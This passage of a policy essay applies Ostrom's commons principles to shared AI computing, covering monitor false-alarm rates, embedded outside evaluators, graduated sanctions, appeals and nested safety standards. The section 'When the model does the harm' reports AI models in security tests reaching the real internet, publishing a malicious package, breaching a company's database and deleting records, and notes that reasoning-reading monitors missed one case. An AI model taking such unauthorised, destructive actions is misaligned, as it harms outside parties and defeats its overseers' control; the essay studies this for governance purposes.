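For half the flags to be right, a better monitor would have to cut false alarms from 5,000 to 19, or from one innocent user in 200 to about one in 50,000. A second check is more promising. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm the flags on 18 attackers and 25 innocent people, so about two flags in five would be right. Independent mistakes are unlikely, though, because the people the first monitor flags wrongly are mostly virologists, security testers and novelists writing about poison,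 and they will look suspicious on the second check for the same reasons. If the second check cleared only 80 percent of them, about 1,000 innocent people would still be flagged alongside the 18 attackers.

In a small shared facility with 500 users and one violator, the same monitor would wrongly flag two or three people and have a 95 percent chance of flagging the violator, so about one flag in four would be correct.

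The flags in the second example are more reliable because violators are a hundred times more common, one in 500 instead of one in 50,000, not because the facility is smaller. If the 500 users were drawn from the same population as the million, there would usually be no violator among them, and nearly every flag would be false. A small facility's advantage is that it has only two or three flags a year, so its staff can telephone each person, read the project proposal and talk to the head of the laboratory before considering penalties. Vetting users before admitting them therefore makes monitoring less work, even if it keeps out no attackers.

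Irrigators rarely had trouble telling whether someone was breaking the rules. A farmer who sees a neighbour's gate open at the wrong hour knows that the neighbour is taking water, whereas a flag on an AI user's biology question only raises a suspicion of misuse.

### Who watches the guards?

Valencian farmers could watch the guards they paid because the guards worked on the same canals. People who depend on a frontier model's safeguards can't check for themselves whether anyone at the developer reviews flagged use. Shared AI therefore needs monitors for its users and someone to check on the operator. The main candidates are the facility's own staff, government institutes, and outside evaluators to whom the developer grants access.

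Staff know the systems best and can act within minutes. But they work for the operator, which pays them, decides what they may publish and may not welcome bad news. A public centre that must keep its machines busy to justify its budget has some reason to go easy on a productive user. In that respect its staff are closer to the guards in Dhulikhel than to those in Jylachitti.

Taxpayers fund government institutes on behalf of potential victims as well as users, so the institutes do not need the developer's money and can publish unwelcome findings. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. This will directly affect a shared facility, since many of its requests will come from AI agents working for people, and a monitor that relies on reading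 an agent's reasoning will have less to read.

An institute with voluntary access to a company's models depends on the company's goodwill. A US Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, would instead require providers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency access, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. But the agency's work includes breaking into foreign computers, so it might value the same abilities that a safety monitor should worry about. It also rarely publishes what it learns.

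The case for letting outsiders work inside the companies is that tests at the end of development come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that arose long before outsiders usually test a model. Much also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model that its own staff are using. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

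On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so trusted outsiders should see it and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace. The terms, as quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), compare them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and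 details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two companies' terms with those of two reports on Anthropic that METR published the same autumn.

| Evaluators | What they could see | What the company may do to the report |
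|---|---|---|
| METR, on misalignment at Anthropic (20 October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or remove any part |
| METR, on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research (5 November) | Extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Remove any non-public information |
| METR, under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Remove information in narrow categories |
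| OpenAI's four assessors (November) | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Remove confidential information and ask for a delay |

The rights a company holds on paper are a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under the harshest terms in the table, and Anthropic removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. This makes sense, since a reviewer who sees little has little to leak. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had both a commercial reason and a respectable safety reason to do this, and an outsider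 can't tell how much each mattered.

METR did have the right to announce that the removals had happened and to say which conclusions depended on them, so readers know where they are relying on trust. It was also free to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

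A monitor that can publish its findings still can't stop anyone. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

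Gyges wrote in September, before the terms appeared. The terms address one part of the complaint, since Anthropic gave up its veto, but the rest mostly still applies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's work on the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time, with about fifteen interviews. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic made this commitment voluntarily and could presumably end it. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, raised a different concern, that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

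Evaluators' funding is the other weak point. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Few evaluators can afford to work that way. In September Anthropic also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least 1 billion dollars over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

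A hypothetical evaluator has five clients, each of which pays it 10 million dollars a year. If it publishes a damning report on one client and that client leaves, it loses a fifth of its income, and the other four notice. If the five companies instead paid the same 50 million into a common fund, and an independent board decided who evaluated whom, a damning report would not reduce the evaluator's income. American stockbrokers already pay for their own supervision in roughly this way, through a body called FINRA, under government oversight. King & Spalding report that the US Treasury secretary has discussed a similar model with the AI industry. This model is also close to how the households of Jylachitti paid their guards, except in whom the guards should answer to.

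Ostrom's monitors answer to the users, which is right for a forest because the users lose the trees if monitoring fails. It would be a mistake for a dangerous model, because the 1,000 scientists who would vote against screening would also prefer a lax monitor. A public centre's monitors can answer to its users on queue-jumping and wasted hours. On misuse that would hurt strangers, they should answer to a board on which users are a minority, alongside people from health agencies, hospitals or banks. Such a board can't judge individual flags, but it could ask each year how many there were, how many were right and how long staff took to review them.

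### Inspecting private work

A farmer can check a neighbour's canal gate without learning anything about the neighbour's marriage or debts, but reading someone's requests to an AI model may well reveal private matters. Scientists type in unpublished ideas, companies type in plans, and hospitals may include patient details. Inspection good enough to judge a user's purpose is bound to be intrusive.

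That is why some customers insist on zero data retention. Dean and Larsen leave those customers' transcripts out of the log, which is sensible but leaves a gap, because an attacker would want the same agreement. A provider can narrow the gap by offering it only to customers whose identity it has checked thoroughly, so that customers must disclose who they are to keep their use private.

A classifier can scan requests as they arrive and keep only those it flags, so that no person sees the rest. In the example with a million users, staff would read requests from about 5,000 innocent users, or 0.5 percent, to find 19 attackers. That seems easy to justify if the attackers could cause an epidemic and hard to justify if they could only cheat at homework. An operator could reduce the intrusion by letting one group of staff read the flagged text without names while another group holds the names.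 The operator would match the two only when the readers confirm the suspicion.

Legitimate researchers on dangerous subjects can look like attackers. Almost any monitor would flag the Louisiana team that built a tool for corrupting AI coding assistants, and most people who work on defences against pandemics. If the monitors stop them every week, the honest ones will go elsewhere, possibly to models with published weights, whose use nobody monitors. Registering such projects in advance would let reviewers check a flag briefly when it matched the registered purpose and closely when it didn't. The reviewers who understand the work best tend to be rivals in the same field, so the centre would need its own specialists, or reviewers from another country who are bound to secrecy.

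The people who work on a project already know what it is for without reading anyone's files. Laboratory colleagues are public compute's closest equivalent to the farmer waiting by the canal. But a farmer goes short when a neighbour steals water, while a colleague may share the credit for a result obtained by breaking the rules, so few people will report a friend or supervisor. They would be more likely to do so if they could go to someone outside the university, and if the centre promised that the rest of the team would not lose its computing time because of an honest report.

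## Do graduated sanctions work when one violation may be catastrophic?

In Ostrom's long-lived commons, the penalty for a first offence was usually small, such as a few pennies or some sake. Most of the practical advantages of mild penalties would carry over to a shared supercomputer, but not to violations so harmful that even one would be unacceptable.

### Why a small penalty can be enough

Monitors make mistakes, and mild penalties limit the harm from those mistakes. Game theorists often study a much harsher rule, the grim trigger, under which a single violation ends cooperation for good. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review, points out that under this rule one false report is enough to destroy an arrangement that everybody was honouring. Under a graduated rule, the penalty rises with the number of past violations, so an innocent person who is falsely reported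 once loses little and can keep taking part.

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest users each year. If a single flag means expulsion, an honest user who stays for ten years has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 percent, chance of losing access unfairly. If expulsion takes three flags, the chance is about one in 70,000. Those figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but a virologist whose ordinary work looks suspicious may be flagged repeatedly for the same reason. With a 20 percent chance of a flag each year, the virologist would have an 89 percent chance of losing access within ten years under the first rule and a 32 percent chance under the second. Graduated sanctions help, but the virologist still needs a human reviewer who understands the work.

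Mild penalties also keep violators in the group. An expelled farmer still lives beside the canal but no longer helps to clean it and has little reason to respect its rules. Each small fine reassures the other members that the guards are paying attention.

Harsh first penalties also discourage people from reporting their own accidents. A researcher who faces expulsion for uploading a forbidden dataset by mistake will be tempted to delete it and keep quiet. American aviation regulators deal with this by waiving the penalty for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA.

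Historians have found less support for graduation itself. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, studied historical commons in Europe and concluded that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom had suggested. Commoners reserved them mainly for immediate threats to the resource. Forsman, De Moor and colleagues (2021) compared Dutch commons and found more sanctioning rules in the first half of a common's life than in the second, so penalties may have helped establish these institutions but not preserve them. They also found that sanctioning was associated with the use of non-renewable underground resources but not renewable ones, so commoners may have been stricter about resources that could not be replenished.

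### What laboratory groups did with fines

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people would punish each other without an outside authority, and whether doing so would help. Their groups could make agreements, impose fines, or do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes the design and results of these experiments.

Eight people played 20 to 30 rounds at computers. In each round of the harder version, each player divided 25 tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared pool. Each token in the pool paid 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token in the pool. The group earned the most when the pool held 36 tokens, which paid 14 cents each. If the players acted selfishly, the total should reach 64, where each token paid only 7 cents. Above 72, tokens in the pool paid less than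 the safe investment.

In the fining experiments, players first completed ten rounds without fines and could see what each of the others had invested. After that, a player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Players paid often, especially when the fee was low and the fine large, even though punishment is a public good and purely selfish players would never pay for it.

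| Rules in the 25-token game | Share of the maximum gain from the pool | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | −3% | |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fines, no discussion | 39%, but fees and fines used up the improvement | |
| One discussion, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | |
| Groups that agreed on their own investments and fines | 93% | 4% |
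| Groups offered that choice that did not agree | 56% | 42% |

Fines on their own did little good. Some players who had been fined took "blind revenge" on people who had invested little, suspecting them of imposing the fine. The best results came from groups that chose their own rules and fines, which supports Ostrom's third principle as much as her fifth. But only four of the six groups did so, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

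Later experiments support penalties in general. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2006 study in seven European laboratories. Participants chose between a group whose members could reward cooperators and punish defectors and a group whose members could do neither. In five laboratories, most people joined the group with sanctions, where they cooperated more and earned more. Results in the other two were in the same direction but weaker.

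None of these experiments compared penalties that rise with each offence against penalties that don't, so none isolates the effect of graduation. They also gave every group many rounds to recover from overuse. A player who broke a promise cost the others some cents, and the others could complain before the next round.

### When a gentle start is efficient

Mathematical models compare graduated and strict penalties more directly. In the model in Iwasa and Lee's 2013 paper, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, fines that grow with the offence can maximise the group's total payoff when people differ, though the model leaves out the cost of punishing.

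An invented example shows why differences between users matter. Suppose 100 users of a computing centre break a minor rule. A warning would stop 90 of them, and the other 10 would stop only after a month's suspension. If the centre suspends everyone immediately, users lose 100 months of access in total. If it warns everyone first, 10 people break the rule again and are suspended, so users lose 10 months. Warning first saves 90 months of access but allows 10 more violations, so it is better as long as one violation does less harm than the loss of nine months' access. If all 100 users were alike, the centre could find the lightest penalty that worked and use it from the start.

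Queue-jumping easily passes that test. An attempt to make a pathogen more dangerous fails it by a huge margin.

*Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) models small groups whose members decide whether to contribute to a common goal, such as limiting climate change. If too few contribute, everyone in the group may lose everything. The paper compares a fixed fine with a graduated fine of the same average size, which rises with the number of group members who don't contribute. At low levels of risk, groups reached the goal more than three times as often when both the fine and the tax that paid for enforcement were graduated as when both were fixed.

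That result's apparent support for gentle penalties under catastrophic risk depends on how many defectors the group can tolerate. In the main example, three contributors out of four are enough, so one defector does no damage. The fine rises most steeply around the number of defectors the group can tolerate. If the goal required all four players, as preventing an engineered epidemic may require restraint from every user, the same formula would put even one defector past that point, and the first offence would draw a heavy fine.

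The answer may also depend on who interacts with whom. In the model in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013), graduated punishment did better when players met at random, and strict punishment did better when they mostly met their neighbours. Users of a public supercomputer are probably more like neighbours, since they work in the same laboratories and fields year after year, but the model is too abstract to settle which kind of punishment a computing centre should use.

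### How much can expulsion deter?

Expulsion is the heaviest penalty that most operators can impose by themselves. Let *v* be what access is worth to a user each month, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the user gives to next month compared with this one. Access from next month onwards is then worth

*v*δ + *v*δ² + *v*δ³ + … = *v*δ/(1 − δ).

Let *p* be the chance that the operator detects a violation, and *b* what the user gains from it. If detection leads to expulsion, a user who weighs gains against losses will comply when

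*p* × *v*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*.

With *p* = 0.2, *v* = 10 and δ = 0.9, future access is worth 90, and expulsion deters any gain up to 18. Doubling either the chance of detection or the value of access raises that limit to 36. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* uses a model with the same structure, in which the combined effect of enforcement depends on the chance of inspection multiplied by the fine.

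Lighter penalties deter less. The table uses the same numbers and assumes that every detection leads to the same penalty.

| Penalty for each detection | Largest gain that it deters |
|---|---|
| Warning | 0 |
| One month's suspension | 1.8 |
| Five months' suspension | 7.4 |
| Expulsion | 18 |

Suppose the operator gives two warnings and expels a user at the third detection. A calculating user who gains 10 from each violation would never break the rule if the first detection meant expulsion, but under the milder rule they can keep violating until the second warning and then stop, after ten violations on average. People are often less calculating, and a small fine may have been enough for the many Castellón offenders who appear only once in a year's records. An operator can't count on a mild penalty to stop somebody who planned the violation.

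A user who gains 25 from each violation will continue even at the risk of expulsion. Each detection takes an average of 1/*p*, or five, violations, so this user commits an average of five violations if expelled at the first detection and 15 if expelled at the third. If one violation in 1,000 causes a harm of 1,000,000, the expected harm is 1,000 per violation, or 5,000 in total under the strict rule and 15,000 under the graduated one.

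The strict rule leads to a third of the expected harm of the lenient rule, but that is still too much. Better detection would deter this user, since at *p* = 0.3 expulsion deters gains up to 27. But somebody who doesn't care about expulsion would still cause an expected harm of 1,000 under perfect detection, because the penalty comes after the first violation. A safeguard that blocked 99 percent of attempts would reduce the lenient rule's expected harm from 15,000 to 150, which is 33 times lower than under the strict rule without the safeguard. For catastrophic harms, an operator should first work on measures that act before the violation, such as screening requests, reviewing sensitive projects before they start and keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data, because these matter much more than how severely it punishes a first offence.

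### People and states that expulsion does not reach

Under the formula, expulsion barely deters users who care little about future access. If a user gives next month a tenth as much weight as this month (δ = 0.1), the largest gain that expulsion deters falls from 18 to about 0.2. A thief using a stolen password loses nothing when the operator closes the account, because it belongs to someone else.

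Honest researchers also have less to lose as their projects end. In the last week of a 12-month NAIRR project, a researcher loses almost nothing by being expelled unless it also affects the next application. Putting part of the penalty on the university would help, since it will want computing time for decades. But that would also punish colleagues who did nothing wrong, so a centre should probably penalise only universities that ignored warnings.

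A hosted model's provider has a weaker threat, because a banned user can switch to a model with published weights. In the formula, *v* is the value of access over the next best alternative. If the alternative is nearly as good, *v* might fall from 10 to 2, and expulsion would deter gains only up to 3.6. If the user can instead open a new account and lose only the equivalent of 1, the limit falls to 0.2. Thorough identity checks therefore strengthen the penalty by making it harder to return under another name.

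A hostile state is harder still to sanction. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The company called it the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic could disrupt the campaign, but it could not expel the group's sponsor from anything the sponsor valued. The state could pay for new accounts, use other companies' models or build its own.

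States that share a facility have more influence over each other. They could suspend a violator's votes or computing time, or stop supplying it with chips. But a state that hosts the facility could keep using it, and a state with a strong AI industry of its own would not miss its share much. Expulsion would most hurt the members that could not build such a facility themselves.

### Penalties in force

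Public compute programmes have some penalties, but not all are graduated. British applicants who miss their peer review deadline lose their own application, a penalty that is severe for a small lapse but predictable and easy to apply. If a project misuses a machine, the operator can cancel its computing hours or close its accounts.

American rules on federal grants come closer to graduated sanctions. An agency can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, suspend or end the grant, and start proceedings to bar the recipient from future awards. It must also give the recipient a chance to object. These rules apply to organisations that hold grants, such as the start-ups whose federal grants make them eligible for NAIRR, but a researcher who receives only computing time has no money to return.

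A programme could still charge for the misused computing time. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, a project that misused 50,000 GPU-hours would owe $100,000. Few researchers could pay that, so the contract would have to be with their university, which would then have a reason to supervise them. The charge could also rise in steps, from the value of the misused hours to the value of the whole allocation. Repayment would deter a laboratory from running commercial work on free computing time, but it would not be an adequate response to misuse that caused an epidemic.

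Companies that host models use warnings, suspensions and bans, and they take further steps against serious misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological misuse. Anthropic also used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. Sharing intelligence with other companies makes it harder for a banned attacker to move to a competitor.

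For lesser violations, Anthropic has described applying stricter filters to users who repeatedly break its rules and lifting the filters after a period with few or no violations. That is a graduated sanction in Ostrom's sense, and it lets honest users regain normal access after a period of violations. Harré suggests something similar for the evolutionary model of firms and AI agents, in which each agent's count of past violations declines over time.

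A very large, open community can also use graduated sanctions, as Wikipedia does. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) describes how Wikipedia's sanctions start with posted warnings and can end in a ban. It recommends that the operator of a shared data platform and its users decide on penalties together, as the most successful laboratory groups did. But Wikipedia editors can see and reverse a bad edit within minutes, while nobody can undo a user's download of a pathogen design.

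### Appeals

Valencia's water court deals with a dispute in a morning, and both farmers can walk there. People who share an AI system may be on different continents, but they need a way to resolve disputes that is as quick and easy to reach. It must also cover disputes with the monitors, as *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) makes explicit in its version of Ostrom's sixth principle.

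A user whose account Anthropic or OpenAI has closed can appeal through an online form. This is fast and free, but the company is judging its own decision. Suing in California is not a practical alternative for a researcher in Nairobi who loses a subscription costing 20 dollars a month. In a public programme, the user usually appeals by letter to the office that made the decision.

Internet domain names have had a better system since 1999. A company that believes someone else has registered its trademark as a web address in bad faith can bring the case to an approved body, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva. A single expert normally decides a simple case from written documents in about two months, for a fee of $1,500. The parties can be in any two countries. Everyone who registers a name accepts the procedure in the contract, and the firm managing the registration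 carries out the decision by transferring or cancelling the name. Either side can still go to court.

A computing centre or model host could copy most of this. It also controls access, so it could restore an account on the day an outside expert ruled for the user. The fee would have to be much lower, and perhaps the operator would pay it unless the appeal was frivolous. The EU's Digital Services Act uses similar independent bodies for disputes between users and online platforms. Users pay little or nothing, and the bodies should normally decide within 90 days, but the platform does not have to accept the result. A public programme could promise in advance to accept it.

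In safety cases, unlike trademark cases, an operator that explains exactly why it flagged a request also teaches an attacker how to avoid the next flag. British courts face a similar problem in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer sees the secret evidence and argues for a person who cannot see it. An appeals panel could similarly have a biologist or security expert examine the evidence in confidence.

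The panel also needs a rule on access while the appeal is pending. For a dispute over queue-jumping, the user should keep access, since another two weeks of use does little harm. For a suspected weapons project, the operator should suspend access immediately, and the panel should have to decide within days. That deadline would limit a wrongly suspended scientist's loss of access to a week.

A panel with authority over Anthropic would not have helped ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in June 2026, because it could not have overruled the American order that cut off the agency's access. States that share a frontier system would need a treaty that sets out who settles disputes between them and whether one of them may cut off the others while a dispute is pending.

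### When the model does the harm

The violators discussed so far have been people or states, but in 2026 AI models broke into outside systems during security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases at the company, and its September assessment added a fourth. In each, a Claude model was working on an exercise that involved attacking a fictional target to retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

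Anthropic judged the Claude Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model found a disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public site that distributes most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

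Anthropic first concluded that the models had mistaken the internet for a simulation, because their written reasoning repeatedly described it as one. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points, editing the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic instead attributed the behaviour to reasoning biased towards whatever let the task continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a narrow goal.

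Graduated sanctions would have almost no effect here. The people who started the tests did not want to attack a stranger's database, so warning or banning them would penalise people who intended no harm. It would also leave the next copy of the model unchanged. The deterrence formula does not apply to the model either, because the model loses nothing when it is expelled. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together, includes a ladder of warnings, rate limits, suspensions and bans. It acknowledges that for agents that keep no memory between sessions, these penalties can only contain the damage. A rate limit, for example, slows harmful activity whatever the agent's reasons for it.

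Slowing things down can still be useful. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person or a program to step in. In Anthropic's tests, its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the cybersecurity filters that it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

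Punishment would also have been slow. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. That incident happened in January and came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

Retraining is the closest equivalent to a penalty that changes a model. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The improvement is large, but a facility that ran such a task ten times could still expect about three serious violations, with a 97 percent chance of at least one if the runs were independent.

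Penalties make more sense for the organisations that run the models. An operator that leaves a connection open once could face an outside inspection, and one that does it again could lose permission to test models without their safeguards. Organisations keep records, want to stay in business and can change their procedures, so Ostrom's fifth principle works for them much as it does for irrigators. Anthropic has since set security requirements for outside partners that test its models without safeguards.

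Better isolation would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. A shared facility therefore needs to be able to stop a running agent, even if its network is well configured.

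### Two tracks

Defenders of graduated sanctions can fairly reply that most violations could not cause a catastrophe. On a public supercomputer, they are likely to be late reports, shared passwords, commercial work on research time and jobs that exceed their allowance. A centre that treated these as potential catastrophes would lose good users and overload its staff with investigations. The reasons for mild first penalties all apply to these cases, and the centre has years to learn what works.

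That suggests two tracks. On the ordinary track, the centre would publish a ladder of sanctions that starts with a warning, then moves to a short suspension, a longer one, and finally exclusion from the next round of applications. Old violations would be dropped from the record over time. Users would help write the ladder and sit on the appeals panel.

On the other track, suspicion of any act on a short list would lead to an immediate suspension of access as a precaution. The list might include weapons-related work, attempts to break into other systems, tampering with the monitors and copying restricted weights. Staff would review the case within a day or two and restore access if the suspicion proved wrong. Only a confirmed and deliberate act would lead to expulsion and a report to the police or the national security authorities.

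The burden of such stops depends on how many are false. In the earlier example of a facility with 500 users, a good monitor wrongly flagged two or three people a year. Suspending each of them for two days would lose about five user-days. For a service with a million users, the same monitor would wrongly suspend about 5,000 people a year, too many for a small appeals panel to hear. The provider would do better to block the flagged request and suspend only users whom a second check also flagged.

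Historical commons provide some evidence against this scheme. De Moor and colleagues found that commoners used rising penalties mostly for immediate threats to the resource, which is nearly the reverse of what the scheme proposes. But a community could usually survive one such threat, such as too many animals on a meadow, and rising penalties were a way to stop it from happening repeatedly.

Deciding which track a violation belongs on will also be hard. An attacker can prepare with steps that each look minor, such as a shared password, an oversized download, or a few requests that the model refuses. If each goes onto the ordinary ladder and expires after a year, a patient attacker could take one step every 13 months and never get past a warning. The centre should therefore let late reports and queue-jumping expire quickly, but keep security violations on record for much longer and have one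 person review them together.

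## Can nested bodies hold one safety standard?

Expelling a dangerous user protects other people only if no other provider admits the same person. The United States, the EU, Britain and India run separate public computing schemes, and companies run far more capacity. Ostrom's last two principles concern systems like this, in which many bodies each govern a part.

The eighth principle, nested enterprises, concerns layers of governance, such as the seven Valencian canals and the joint meeting of their chief officers. Polycentric governance is the broader idea that several centres of authority decide partly independently of each other. These centres may form layers, as in Valencia, or overlap side by side, as city and university police do. Vincent Ostrom, Elinor's husband, used the word "polycentric" in a 1961 article with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren about American cities, whose many small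 local governments reformers wanted to merge.

Elinor Ostrom recalled in her Nobel lecture that her teams' studies of policing had not found one case in which a large centralised department did better overall than smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods. Size helped more with work such as running a crime laboratory, which small departments could share. Shared AI infrastructure could divide its work in a similar way. Staff at a computing centre know their users, but finding out whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen takes rare specialists, and it makes little sense for every centre to hire its own.

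The seventh principle, that outside authorities do not override the users' rules, protects local variety. This principle and the eighth, on nested bodies, were among the less well supported in the case counts by Cox and colleagues.

### Local freedom and a common minimum

A safety standard binds everyone, so it has to override some local rules. Stern warned that local bodies with full autonomy may push their costs onto outsiders. A computing centre with honest staff and an elected board could still do this by accepting a paying customer whose project mostly endangered people in other countries.

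The usual legal remedy is a floor, meaning a minimum standard that lower bodies may exceed but not undercut. It needs to cover only decisions that affect outsiders, such as which projects on pathogens a centre accepts. The users can still decide how to divide computing hours and what to do about late reports. Some rules that look local do affect outsiders, though, such as a requirement to publish results that also covers model weights.

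The bodies also have to agree on what the standard covers. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) lists four meanings of "AI safety": making systems pursue the goals people intend, testing for dangerous abilities, making deployed systems reliable, and designing institutions to govern developers. Two centres could both certify a project as safe after checking different things.

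### Twenty centres and one applicant

Suppose 20 centres each wrongly admit a barred user 5 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the user may try them all. The chance that every centre refuses is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the user has a 64 percent chance of getting in somewhere. If there is only one centre, and a second body with the same independent error rate must also approve the user, the chance of getting in is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

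| Arrangement | Chance that the barred user gets in |
|---|---|
| One centre | 5% |
| 20 centres that decide separately | 64% |
| 20 centres, and one refusal counts at all of them | 5% |
| 20 centres, and after one refusal the rest make a tenth as many mistakes | 14% |
| One centre, and a second body must also approve | 0.25% |
| 20 centres, each with its own second body | 4.9% |
| 19 strict centres (1% error) and one lax one (50%) | 59% |

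Layers in sequence strengthen a standard, but rival centres weaken it unless they share refusals. Twenty separate centres with two layers each are only about as safe as one centre with a single layer. In the last row, almost all of the risk comes from one centre, so extra care at the other 19 does little, as in Hirshleifer's sea wall example.

The assumption of independence matters for both layers in sequence and rival centres. If the second layer only reads the first one's file, it will repeat the first one's mistakes. If it does its own check on one application in five and approves the rest unread, a user who should be refused has about a 4 percent chance of approval, hardly better than with one layer. Layers in sequence should therefore use different checks. Rival centres are safer when they make the same mistakes, because a user caught by one will be caught by all, so they should use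 the same checks.

These safeguards also exclude more honest users. If each centre wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest applicants, someone who can try 20 centres will almost certainly find a place. If the centres share refusals, one mistake shuts that person out everywhere. If applicants must pass two layers in sequence, nearly 10 percent of honest ones fail. Centres that share refusals therefore need the quick outside appeal described in the previous section. They should also share only refusals made on safety grounds, because a programme like NAIRR turns down many proposals for weak methods or poor estimates of computing time, which are not evidence of danger.

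### Europe's two levels

EuroHPC has both kinds of arrangement. The EU and the participating states each allocate their own share of time on the supercomputers they bought together, so the two levels partly operate in parallel. A researcher whom the EU's reviewers reject can apply to the national programme. If both programmes have the same error rate, this second route raises the chance of a wrong admission from 5 to about 10 percent. A firm with subsidiaries in five participating countries might have six routes, which would raise the chance to 26 percent.

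The centre that hosts the machine is the natural place for a second safety check, because every project has to run there whichever level made the award. If it checked safety and kept a record of its refusals, even a firm with six routes to the machine would have about a 1 percent chance of getting an unsafe project through. National authorities would still decide which of their scientists deserve time, so they would keep the right to organise in everything except the safety check.

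Such a check would also fill a gap in EU law, because the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A condition in the contract for computing time could cover them.

### "Reverse federalism"

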